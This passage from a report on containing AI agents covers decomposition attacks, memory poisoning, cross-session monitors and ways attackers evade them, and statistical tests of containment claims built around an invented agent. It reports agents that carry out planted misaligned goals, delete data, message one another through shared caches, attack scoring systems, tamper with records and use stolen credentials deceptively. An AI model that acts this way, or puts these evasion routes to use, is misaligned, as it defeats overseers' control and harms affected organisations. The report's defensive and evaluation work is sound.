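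Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested a version that used two models to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus could write good programs but refused to add flaws. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, was usually willing but rarely succeeded. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama then added the flaw, 43% of attempts succeeded, compared with at most about 3% for either model alone. A perfect memory would have helped Opus little here, because the harmful step happened on a model that Opus's developer didn't run.

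The method also works against newer models. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote dangerous biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-protected models usually refused. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time. When a weak model split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent those to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it got about 51% right. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

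### An espionage campaign in small tasks

Real attackers were already doing this in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

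The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and extracting data, and assigned them to agents running Claude Code. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

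Resetting Claude between sessions would probably have done little to stop the campaign. The attackers' framework kept track of each attack and combined the results of many sessions. Claude also wrote files listing discovered services and stolen passwords, which helped the attackers resume after interruptions. A runtime limit could have interrupted a long task, such as a database extraction that took Claude two to six hours, but the framework could have given the rest to a new session.

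Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them. That work presumably depended on records of more than one session.

### Recognizing the parts from accumulated history

A filter that checks one request at a time performs poorly against decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful question into separate parts. A filter's AUC is the chance that it rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. In 2025 tests by Brown and colleagues, a standard safety filter scored only 0.60 on the separate parts of harmful questions. A larger model used as the filter scored 0.71 without past requests and 0.86 when it could read up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones.

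An attacker can weaken this defense by adding harmless requests. A filter that read only the user's most recent requests failed once harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of its window. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better, but adding enough harmless ones still caused many more false alarms.

Attackers can also spread the work over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a weak model planned a cyberattack and gave GPT-5.2 agents small tasks that looked like ordinary engineering. The weak model couldn't solve any of the chosen hacking exercises alone, but it solved 37–40% with their help. A monitor that read one agent's context at a time caught nearly every attack split within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

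One alternative monitor groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related sessions together. In a separate test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The improvement is useful, but the new monitor still missed about a third of attacks.

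Reading everything may not help. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared three ways to show Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions. Another model then rewrote the suspicious sessions so that each looked harmless on its own, and succeeded completely for 12 of the attacks.

| What the detector reads | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on difficult harmless cases |
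|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full record of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The full record did help the detector catch five of the 12 attacks in which no single session looked suspicious. But it missed six other attacks that it had caught when reading sessions separately, apparently because it overlooked a few suspicious sessions among many that looked like authorized work. The records fit easily into the model's context window, so missing text wasn't the cause. The benchmark is small and uses models from one company, so the ranking might change with other models or better instructions.

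A warning also has to come at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 71 would be too late to stop the theft, while one at message 1 would stop the agent before it had done anything wrong. The best monitors had an AUC of 0.95 on split requests, but all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm after the first harmful commitment and before the attack was complete.

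The agent itself can also be the wrongdoer. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden task across several code submissions. Giving monitors more history didn't expose the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it.

### Corrections that disappear

Clearing an agent's memory also erases users' corrections, which matters even when there is no attacker. If a user corrects an agent on Monday and the operator clears its memory that night, the agent may make the same mistake on Tuesday.

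Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured this with corrections from real coding sessions, such as instructions to clean up temporary files. They gave six models new tasks where the same preferences applied but the instructions didn't mention them. Agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences with nothing carried over and 55.0% with all the earlier rules in context. When software also checked their work against the relevant rules, they satisfied 70.1%. Forgetting was therefore only part of the problem, because agents still failed to satisfy 45% of the preferences when the rules were in context.

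In a second test with simulated users, agents without memory violated 99–100% of the users' preferences on one set of tasks. A system that turned corrections into lasting rules reduced this to 35–69%, depending on the model. Task scores barely changed.

Losing a restriction can be more serious than losing a preference. In Chen's experiment on summarized conversations, agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, while agents with the rule in view never did. An agent that has been fully reset is in roughly the same position as those that never received the rule.

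*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated office and technical work. Agents took no unauthorized actions when a summary kept the restrictions. When the researchers deliberately left the restrictions out, agents took unauthorized actions in 87% of runs, even though they could have completed the task in a permitted way. Urgency alone had little effect. Agents also committed no violations when the forbidden action was technically impossible, so an operator who can't be sure that a summary will keep a restriction can remove the permission instead.

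The effect in ordinary use may be smaller. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, agents broke 7 of 24 rules that a summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of 137 that it had kept (19%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

Agents can also lose what they learned from their own mistakes. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed 185 tasks that an agent had previously got wrong. Keeping lessons from those mistakes nearly doubled the share it solved in all three later attempts, from 9.7% to 18.9%. Even with the lessons, the agent failed at least one of the three attempts on more than 80% of the tasks.

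Agents don't always store the right part of an exchange, so defenders sometimes lose less in a reset than it appears. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that when one agent, OpenJarvis, stored proposals with limits on where they applied, it kept those limits only 4–11% of the time. Another, Hermes, kept outdated values after a revision in 27–47% of cases. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents saved users' claims that then caused errors in later sessions. Taking a claim back in conversation reduced Hermes's later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%. In a related test, two rounds of editing the stored notes reduced failures more, from 35.3% to 29.9%.

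Keeping the full transcript of a mistake can even make an agent more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small language models that had just made a tool request and received an error. With the failed request in the transcript, they repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the request in the transcript, regardless of the reply. For such models, starting a new session with a short note about what to avoid might work better than continuing the conversation.

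### Agent memory and overseer records

A supporter of short memory could reply that an operator can clear the agent's context and notes after every session and still keep a log of each request, action and result outside the agent's reach. In the payroll example, the agent would treat the third request as new, but a monitor reading the log could connect it with the first two.

This arrangement keeps much of the benefit of a reset, because planted text in the log won't reach the next session. But the text could still mislead a monitor that is a language model. Azarafrooz warns that messages that are harmless in separate sessions can form instructions to the monitor when it reads them together. During two months of attacks on the monitor built by Brown and colleagues, testers tried to fool it with fake approvals and fake filter results. It caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%).

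The log addresses the first loss but not the second, because the agent can't read the log and so isn't reminded of the restrictions in it. Somebody has to put those restrictions back into the next session, for example by having the harness load a short list of approved rules. That list is a form of persistent memory, but a person can read and check it far more easily than six months of an agent's notes.

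### The price of keeping records

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping logs. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day and each produces 100,000 tokens of text. At about four bytes per token, the logs take up 400 megabytes a day, or roughly 150 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Screenshots and copies of files would take more.

Reading the logs is much harder. The same sessions produce about 75 million words a day. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 5,000 hours, which would require more than 600 full-time readers. AI monitors can do most of this work, as they did for METR's investigators, but people still have to deal with the monitors' mistakes. If a service had a million harmless conversations a day, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would wrongly flag 14,700 of them. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 1,225 hours.

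Better detectors could reduce that burden. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each new request with a pooled history of earlier ones, without using accounts or internet addresses. The system detected more than 76% of harmful projects with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. It needed little computing per request, whereas having a large model reread the history every time would be slow and expensive.

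Of the drawbacks of keeping logs, the loss of privacy may be the hardest to reduce. The logs needed to catch a few attackers also contain other people's source code, medical questions and accidentally pasted passwords. A user might choose an agent without memory to avoid leaving such a record. Identity checks would make the logs more useful, because the monitor has to link related requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that when attackers could use accounts with no visible connection and retry after a refusal, none of the tested defenses reliably stopped them without blocking too many harmless requests. Stronger identity checks would help, but they would reduce privacy and limit access for people who can't or won't identify themselves.

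An operator could limit the intrusion by deleting logs after 30 days, but the payroll thief could then wait 31 days between requests. Keeping only each user's most suspicious requests would also expose less, but a system that judges each request separately will tend to discard the innocent-looking requests that a decomposition attack is designed to produce.

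## How can a claim of containment be tested?

The agent that repaired auth.ts is called Mender here. The containment claim made earlier was that Mender would alter a repository other than its assigned one in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions if each session had a new container, a new credential and a 20-minute limit.

This claim could be false if a session leaves something behind that affects later ones, if the limits do little to reduce harm, or if harm is rare in single sessions but common when hundreds run together. Six tests, done in order, check for these problems.

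### Finding the routes and marking them

Testers first list every place where one session can write and a later one can read. They can use the kinds of external state described earlier, from stored memory to model weights, as a checklist. They should also copy the disk, accounts and shared services before a session and compare the copies with the state afterward, because sessions may change things nobody expected.

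A single service can give agents several ways to leave messages. On OpenAI's package server, METR found that agents left messages by creating directories in a cache, by filling in property fields on cached files, and by requesting discussion pages with invented names, which the server then stored. A tester who listed only the tools that write files would have missed the page requests.

Agents may also switch to another route when an operator closes one. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave agents misaligned goals that they couldn't yet act on, and tested whether the agents would pass these goals to later agents. When the researchers removed the memory tool, agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions. The list therefore has to include places that agents could use but currently don't.

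Even a careful list covers only the routes that the testers thought of or observed. It also doesn't show how often agents use them.

The second test measures what passes from one session to later ones. Testers plant a marker, such as a long random string, in one session and search for it in everything that later sessions receive. For Mender, they would put a different marker in each place on the list, so that a match would reveal the route. The search has to include text that the harness adds, because a marker could reach the model before it uses any tool if the agent loads its memory automatically, as HERMES did in the tests by Dash and colleagues.

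Searching for the exact planted text would miss paraphrases, so Yang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each memory contained the text verbatim, paraphrased, in part, or not at all. Some of their test series ran for 60 sessions. With four of the five memory systems, the text affected fewer sessions over time. With Letta, it still affected about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions later, so a test that stops after the next session or two can miss lasting effects.

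If a search finds no marker, the reset probably clears ordinary text from the places tested. But an agent could encode a message in a form that the search doesn't recognize, or convey information through its choice of packages to leave in a cache. The marker test also doesn't measure whether an agent would act on what it reads.

### Comparing harm with and without memory

The third test runs the same tasks under four conditions, combining memory on or off with a short or long time limit. For Mender, the limits could be 20 minutes and eight hours. Each eight-hour session should be compared with 24 short ones, so the total running time is the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using the same tasks in every condition, matching their order and other sources of randomness where possible, and analyzing the results in pairs.

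Das and colleagues came closest to running the memory half of this test. In the first session, the agent's instructions gave it a misaligned goal, but it lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to pursue that goal. In the second, an agent with neutral instructions and an unrelated task could act on it. In one scenario, the first agent treated a wiki folder as a security risk but couldn't delete it, so it saved a note. The second agent, whose task was only to commit some code, read the note and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating guides.

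Across 156 combinations of scenario and model, the later agent carried out the first agent's misaligned goal in 71% of runs with ordinary memory. The rate fell to 34% when a language model checked each memory before the harness stored it, and to 11% without a memory tool. In control runs where the first agent had no misaligned goal, the later agent never took the harmful action.

Removing memory prevented most of the harm, but not all, because the file system remained. The experiment can't show how often a model would have such a goal, since the researchers supplied it. In their wider tests, the goal passed to the later agent in 58% of runs when the instructions stated it explicitly, and in 18% when they described only the agent's values.

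The test has to measure harm directly, because an agent can do its assigned task well and still cause harm. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 288 two-session cases. In one example, an imported note tells an agent to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries, although the company's records name Northstar Travel. The testers then remove the note and ask for an ordinary summary in a new session.

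Agents that had stored such a rule followed it in 59–76% of later sessions, depending on the agent and model. On average, in 56% of sessions the agent followed the rule, completed the requested task and showed nothing unusual in its record. A tester who checked only whether the summary was complete would have missed the wrong recipient. The first session asked agents to adopt a working convention, so these figures don't measure how often agents would store a harmful rule unprompted.

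Task scores also vary for reasons unrelated to memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) reports that agents passed 5 of 16 tasks in which they had used a memory harmfully, and failed 89 of 383 in which they had used one well. It also compared two sets of runs without memory, and each set solved about 18 tasks that the other failed. Adding memory changed about as many results. Testers therefore need to run each condition several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

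When harm is rare, comparing its rate with and without the limits takes many sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1%, testers would need about 2,300 sessions in each condition. For a drop from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000. A more practical test uses tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, so that harm is common enough to compare. This measures how much the limits reduce harm on those tasks, but the reduction may not be the same for rare failures in ordinary work.

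No published evaluation appears to have varied both memory and session length while measuring harm. Das and colleagues capped every session at 60 rounds of tool use. OpenAI varied its agents' reasoning budgets but didn't compare agents with and without a shared place to write.

### Wiping, restarting and waiting

If harm appears, the fourth test is to wipe every place on the list, restart the agents and see whether the behavior returns. The behavior returned after OpenAI wiped its package server on July 6. If it does, testers can restart with a different model, and then with different tasks. If the behavior stops when they change the model, the original model's training is a likely cause. If it stops when they change the tasks, something in the original tasks probably provokes it. If it continues after both changes, they may have failed to wipe something.

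A restart also has to run long enough for the behavior to return. Agents had been using OpenAI's new server for most of a day before they left messages on it, so a one-hour check would have missed them. If the behavior doesn't return, the wipe may have removed its cause, or the conditions that trigger the behavior may not have come up again.

Operators who want to keep useful memories need to know whether they can remove only the harmful ones. *MemSecBench* tested this in 310 cases, each with 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The researchers introduced malicious content, checked that it had entered memory, and made copies of the poisoned state. They gave an agent an ordinary task with one copy and asked an agent to clean up another. Because both started from the same state, the researchers could compare the harm and the repair fairly.

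The malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, selective cleanup removed the malicious content without losing any memory the agent needed, so it failed in almost half. *MemEvoBench* (2026) covers a related problem, in which an agent's memory changes over three rounds, with each answer becoming a new memory. In one condition, the agent has a tool for correcting misleading entries.

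In the fifth test, Mender's testers would keep watching for network traffic, changes to other repositories and attempts to use the old credential after the session had ended and the platform had destroyed the container. If an agent had scheduled a job for a random time in the next 30 days, watching for one day would have about a 3% chance of catching it. Testers could also run a copy of the system with its clock set forward, so that scheduled jobs run early.

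Changing the clock doesn't trigger an effect that depends on an opportunity. Das and colleagues found that a misaligned goal could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work before a later agent carried it out. Testers should therefore create the opportunity, for example by giving a later session access that earlier ones lacked. If they observe no delayed effects, such effects are unlikely under the tested conditions and within the test period, but one could still appear later or somewhere they aren't watching.

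### Many sessions and an impossible task

The sixth test runs many sessions at once, some with tasks that the agents can't complete as intended. ExploitGym included such tasks by accident, and they turned out to be important. Testers who include them deliberately will know which agents are stuck and can compare those agents with the rest.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports a small version of this test. Each of four agents had an arithmetic task and a place to store notes, which the instructions described only as part of its workspace. Two of them needed each other's results. One had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the total by a number that only the other could calculate. Nothing told the agents that others existed or that they shared the storage.

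In two separately built versions of the experiment, both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When the researchers gave each agent private storage and changed nothing else, the agents never both succeeded. This is good evidence that closing a shared channel can prevent coordination when no other channel is available.

The result also depended on a single sentence in the instructions, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs with that sentence and in 1 of 50 without it. Results also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read another agent's entry in all 40 usable runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never did in 50. Much of this difference came from whether agents wrote anything down, since agents read another agent's entry in 493 of the 501 runs where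 one was visible.

Task difficulty also matters. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents work out hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of data points. The agents knew a message board existed, but their instructions didn't mention other agents or ask them to communicate. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra posted most when they could request 8 or 16 data points per function. With 32, some agents decided they had enough data to work alone.

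A test that used only easy tasks could miss the behavior. Communication can be very useful to agents. With eight data points per function, the board raised Gemini 4 Argon's average score from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1.

If a test finds no harmful coordination, that is evidence about groups of that size, using that model on those tasks. It doesn't rule out coordination in a much larger group or between different models.

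### What published evaluations cover

Many multi-session evaluations measure how useful memory is. *MemoryArena* (2026), for example, gives agents connected tasks in which earlier sessions help with later ones. Others measure harm, but with few agents or short sessions. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) uses 120 scripted episodes in which an agent could use outdated or deleted memories, reveal one user's information to another, or forget a restriction.

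| Evaluation | Sessions or agents | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Two sessions, sometimes with 100 unrelated ones between them | Whether a later agent carries out an earlier agent's goal | Different time limits, and goals the researchers didn't supply |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 to 60 sessions in a row | How planted text spreads and affects later sessions | Many agents running at once |
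| *MemSecBench* | A poisoning session, followed by separate tests of harm and cleanup | Persistence, harm and selective cleanup | Long delays and large groups |
| Wang and colleagues | Two sessions | Harmful decisions in work that looks normal | How often agents store harmful rules without a request to adopt a convention |
| Jiang and colleagues | Scripted episodes of 5 to 25 turns | Misuse of memories and restrictions | Models larger than the five small ones tested |
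| Abrahamsson and colleagues | Four agents at once | Use of shared storage | Harmful tasks and large groups |
| Eichhorn and colleagues | Five agents at once | Messages and task scores | Harm, and groups with different models |

None of these evaluations runs hundreds of agents together or resembles a service that operates for weeks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks use episodes lasting minutes, and that sessions of several hours or days would need new testing infrastructure, including persistent environments and realistic interruptions.

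Shapira and colleagues ran agents for two weeks, but they were looking for vulnerabilities, not estimating how often failures happen. One failure disproves a claim that an agent never does something, but not a claim that it does so in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions.

### What 300 clean sessions show

Suppose testers run 300 independent sessions and see no failures. If each session has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

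*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

After a large number *n* of clean sessions, the bound is close to 3/*n*. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would still allow in 30,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 3 |

Supporting Mender's claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 sessions therefore takes about 30,000 sessions without a failure. At 20 minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours of machine time, or a little over four days on 100 machines. One failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. The testers would then need about 47,000 sessions in total, with no further failures, to support the claim.

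Mender's true failure rate also has to be considerably lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, Mender would have a 22% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%.

When a harm takes several steps, the same clean test record can support very different conclusions depending on what a reset erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task divided into four milestones. Testers start the agent just before each milestone and give it ten attempts, and it fails all 40. The aim is to determine, with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task exceeds 1%.

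Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the agent needs at least 169 attempts to finish if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

The 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 9% at each milestone. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row is only about 0.006%. But an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them.

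A reset that really erases progress therefore lets the same evidence cover about 17 times as many attempts. If the agent can save its progress somewhere the operator doesn't wipe, the larger figure no longer applies. Both figures also assume the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, which the test can't establish.

### When one failure leads to others

These calculations assume that one session's result doesn't affect another's. A shared cause can break this assumption even if the sessions never communicate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which either every attempt in a series succeeds or none does. Suppose the attempts succeed in 1% of series, perhaps because a stolen password works everywhere. Two attempts would then both succeed in 1 series out of 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent.

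Communication can have a larger effect. In a second experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, agents had no message board, but they could write to a shared folder that their instructions didn't mention. No agent tried to communicate when the folder was empty. When it contained one note from an invented agent asking others to share data, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight data points per function. GPT-6 Luna never replied, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the note.

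If every test had started with an empty folder, Sol and Astra would have looked safe on this measure. But in deployment, the folder stops being empty as soon as one agent leaves a note.

The chance that at least one agent starts a message board grows with the number of agents. If 1 agent in 10,000 would start one unprompted, a test with 300 agents would have a 97% chance of producing no board. A deployment with 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and hundreds of other agents might then join it. On OpenAI's package server, 76 agents were posting within six hours of the main board's first message, and about 1,200 had used the board within five days.

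Suppose Mender's testers run 300 sessions in three groups of 100, and the sessions within each group share a package cache. If one failure can spread through a whole group, the test has only three independent results. If no group fails, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a group failing is 63%. If all 300 sessions were independent and none failed, the upper bound on the chance of a session failing would be 1%.

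To reduce the bound for a group to 1%, the testers would need 300 clean groups, or 30,000 sessions. Even that wouldn't support Mender's original claim. If a failure spreads to all 100 sessions in a group, the claim requires that fewer than 1 in 10,000 groups fail, and showing this would take about 30,000 clean groups, or three million sessions. Giving each session its own cache would probably be cheaper. Separating the sessions reduces both the risk and the evidence the company needs, provided the marker test confirms that they are separate.

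### Reasons a clean result may be wrong

An agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Das and colleagues used language models to check that their scenarios looked realistic and discarded runs in which the agent's private reasoning mentioned a possible test. They note that an agent might recognize a test without writing that down.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make an agent behave better. OpenAI's agents knew somebody would score their work and attacked other systems to learn about the scorer. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. Testers should therefore keep records where agents can't change them, and compare how agents behave in settings that look more and less like tests.

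Small differences between the test and real use can also change the result. A second researcher on Abrahamsson's team rebuilt their experiment from a written description without seeing the original results. With the original instructions, most of the results were similar, but GPT-5.4 mini agents read one another's entries 28 percentage points less often. For GPT-5.4, 49 of 50 runs were unusable because the replies didn't fit the required format. When the researcher wrote new instructions for the same kind of task, GPT-5.4 agents read one another's entries in 2 of 33 usable runs, compared with 50 of 50 in the original experiment.

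An agent's memory may also be much fuller in use than in a test. Letta had no affected sessions in Yang and colleagues' test with a well-filled memory, but it had the most of any memory system when the same series started with an empty one. Starting with an empty memory exaggerated the danger here, but testers can't assume that it always will.

Even a simple scoring program can produce misleading results. Jiang and colleagues found that five small models had average scores of 78–89%, although none passed more than 10 of the 24 episodes about protecting one user's information from another. But the program counted a refusal to act as a failure, even when refusing was the safe choice. They also had to correct the expected answers in 19 episodes because those answers required a format that no model used.

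Long records create a different problem, because people can't read them all. The AI agents that read most of the 1,300 or so records for METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and they made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

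METR checked the completeness of its records by picking 100 messages at random and tracing them back to the agents that wrote them. Testers can similarly check their analysts by adding known failures to the records and counting how many the analysts find. If the analysts find 80%, a report of no failures in 30,000 sessions puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.25 in 10,000. The testers would then need 37,500 sessions to support Mender's claim. This correction works only if real failures are as easy to find as the planted ones.

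### A containment argument for Mender

The following argument and all its results are invented. Mender is an AI agent that repairs failing tests in the code of the company that uses it. Every session has a new container, a new credential and its own package cache, and the platform destroys the container after 20 minutes. At most 100 sessions work on the same repository in a week, after which the company stops using Mender on that repository.

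The claim has two parts, each made with 95% confidence. The first is that when Mender works in a repository that contains nothing from its earlier sessions, it alters another repository in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. The second is that in a group of 100 sessions on the same repository, the chance that any of them alters another repository is below 1%.

A program measures the harm by comparing all the other repositories with copies made before the test, so the measurement doesn't depend on an AI analyst.

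| Test | Evidence |
|---|---|
| List of places | Testers found 12 places where a session could leave information. The company closed ten, leaving the assigned repository and messages to human reviewers. |
| Markers | Testers planted 500 markers in each place. Later sessions received them only through the assigned repository. |
| Memory and time limits | On tasks that tempted Mender to edit another repository, with extra permissions that made this possible, it did so in 12% of eight-hour sessions with memory. With no memory and 20-minute sessions, it did so in 2% of eight-hour periods. |
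| Wipe and restart | On the same tempting tasks, the behavior returned at about the same rate after a full wipe, so the cause is probably in the model or the tasks. |
| Waiting | Testers saw no delayed changes in 30 days, or in a copy of the system with its clock set a year ahead. |
| Separate sessions | Mender altered no other repository in 30,000 sessions, each with a fresh copy of a repository. |
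| Groups | Mender altered no other repository in 300 groups of 100 sessions, with impossible tasks in a fifth of the sessions. |

The evidence for groups is much weaker than the evidence for separate sessions. If a failure spread through an entire group, as many as 1 in 100 sessions could fail without contradicting the second part of the claim. A reviewer could also paste text from one repository into a task for another, which would connect groups that the testers treated as separate. Mender might have recognized the tests, and the testers may have missed a place where it can write. The claim doesn't cover bad code in the assigned repository or the theft of secrets.

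The company must withdraw the claim and repeat the relevant tests if any of the following happens:

- It changes the model, the harness, the standing instructions or Mender's permissions, or the model starts running noticeably faster.
- It extends the time limit, lets sessions share a cache, or allows more than 100 sessions on one repository.
- It gives Mender a kind of task that the tests didn't include.
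- A marker appears in a session that shouldn't have received it, or somebody tries to use an expired credential.
- Mender alters another repository, or an investigator finds that a test record is false.

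## What must accompany the limits, and what do they cost?

Mender's containment argument relied on many measures besides forgetting and a 20-minute limit, such as separate credentials and package caches. These measures are ordinary security practice, and most are older than today's AI agents. Each partly closes a gap that the two limits leave.

| Gap in the limits | Measure | What it leaves open |
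|---|---|---|
| A copied access key still works after the session | Credentials that expire with the session | Whatever the agent did with the key first, such as creating another account |
| Sessions leave messages for one another | No writable service that two sessions share | The work itself, such as a repository that later sessions read |
| Programs outlive the agent | The platform kills everything the session started | Jobs on systems the platform doesn't control |
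| One command does serious damage | Narrow permissions | Misuse of actions the agent needs for its job |
| The agent deletes data and the copies | Backups under a separate account | Changes since the last backup, and leaked secrets |
| The agent changes its own timer | Enforcement outside the agent's machine | Flaws in the enforcing software |
| Sessions restart indefinitely | A person decides on each renewal | Reviewers who approve without looking |

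### Access that ends with the session

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend "ephemeral credentials that expire when the job is complete" in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The simplest method is to write an expiry time into the credential, but that time has to match the end of the session. If a session lasts 20 minutes and its credential lasts an hour, a stolen copy can work for 40 minutes after the session ends.

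An operator can instead revoke the credential as soon as the session stops. This works only if services check the credential's status on every request. In one of the agencies' invented examples, a customer-support system checked permissions only at startup. When an attacker took over a scheduling component, the agent kept relying on the earlier check and could still manage customers' accounts.

A user's approvals can also outlast a session. A case study in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes the approval rules of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy could therefore run the command in a later session without asking the user again, unless the command looks suspicious.

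Keeping sensitive material away from the agent is safer still. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, while the user's credentials stay outside it. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company cited in IMDA's framework, has a payroll agent that gets a new authorization each month, with a cap on the total payment. Salaries and bank details stay in protected hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes, so it can't leak those details no matter how long it runs or how much it remembers.

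### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they shared a package server that had it. OpenAI's plan of action now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even through another service, except for a controlled service that supplies cached content. Code from these workloads must run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

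The plan assumes that any single part may fail. For example, it includes controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. It also adds decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

However, the plan doesn't shorten sessions or reduce reasoning budgets, even though OpenAI had found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. Instead, OpenAI is trying to detect and stop bad sessions sooner. AI monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

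A response within an hour can interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. OpenAI is working on ending tests automatically if nobody responds. It thinks its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight. IMDA also cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

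OpenAI is also building a tool to simultaneously stop all tests of a given type, or all tests that use a given agent. This would leave fewer agents running that could take over the stopped agents' work.

Killing background processes is easiest when they all run inside a machine the platform can destroy. A job the agent scheduled with an outside cloud provider would still run after the machine is destroyed. To remove such jobs, the platform can attach the session's ID to everything the agent creates and delete anything with that ID when the session ends. This works only if the agent can't create anything without the ID.

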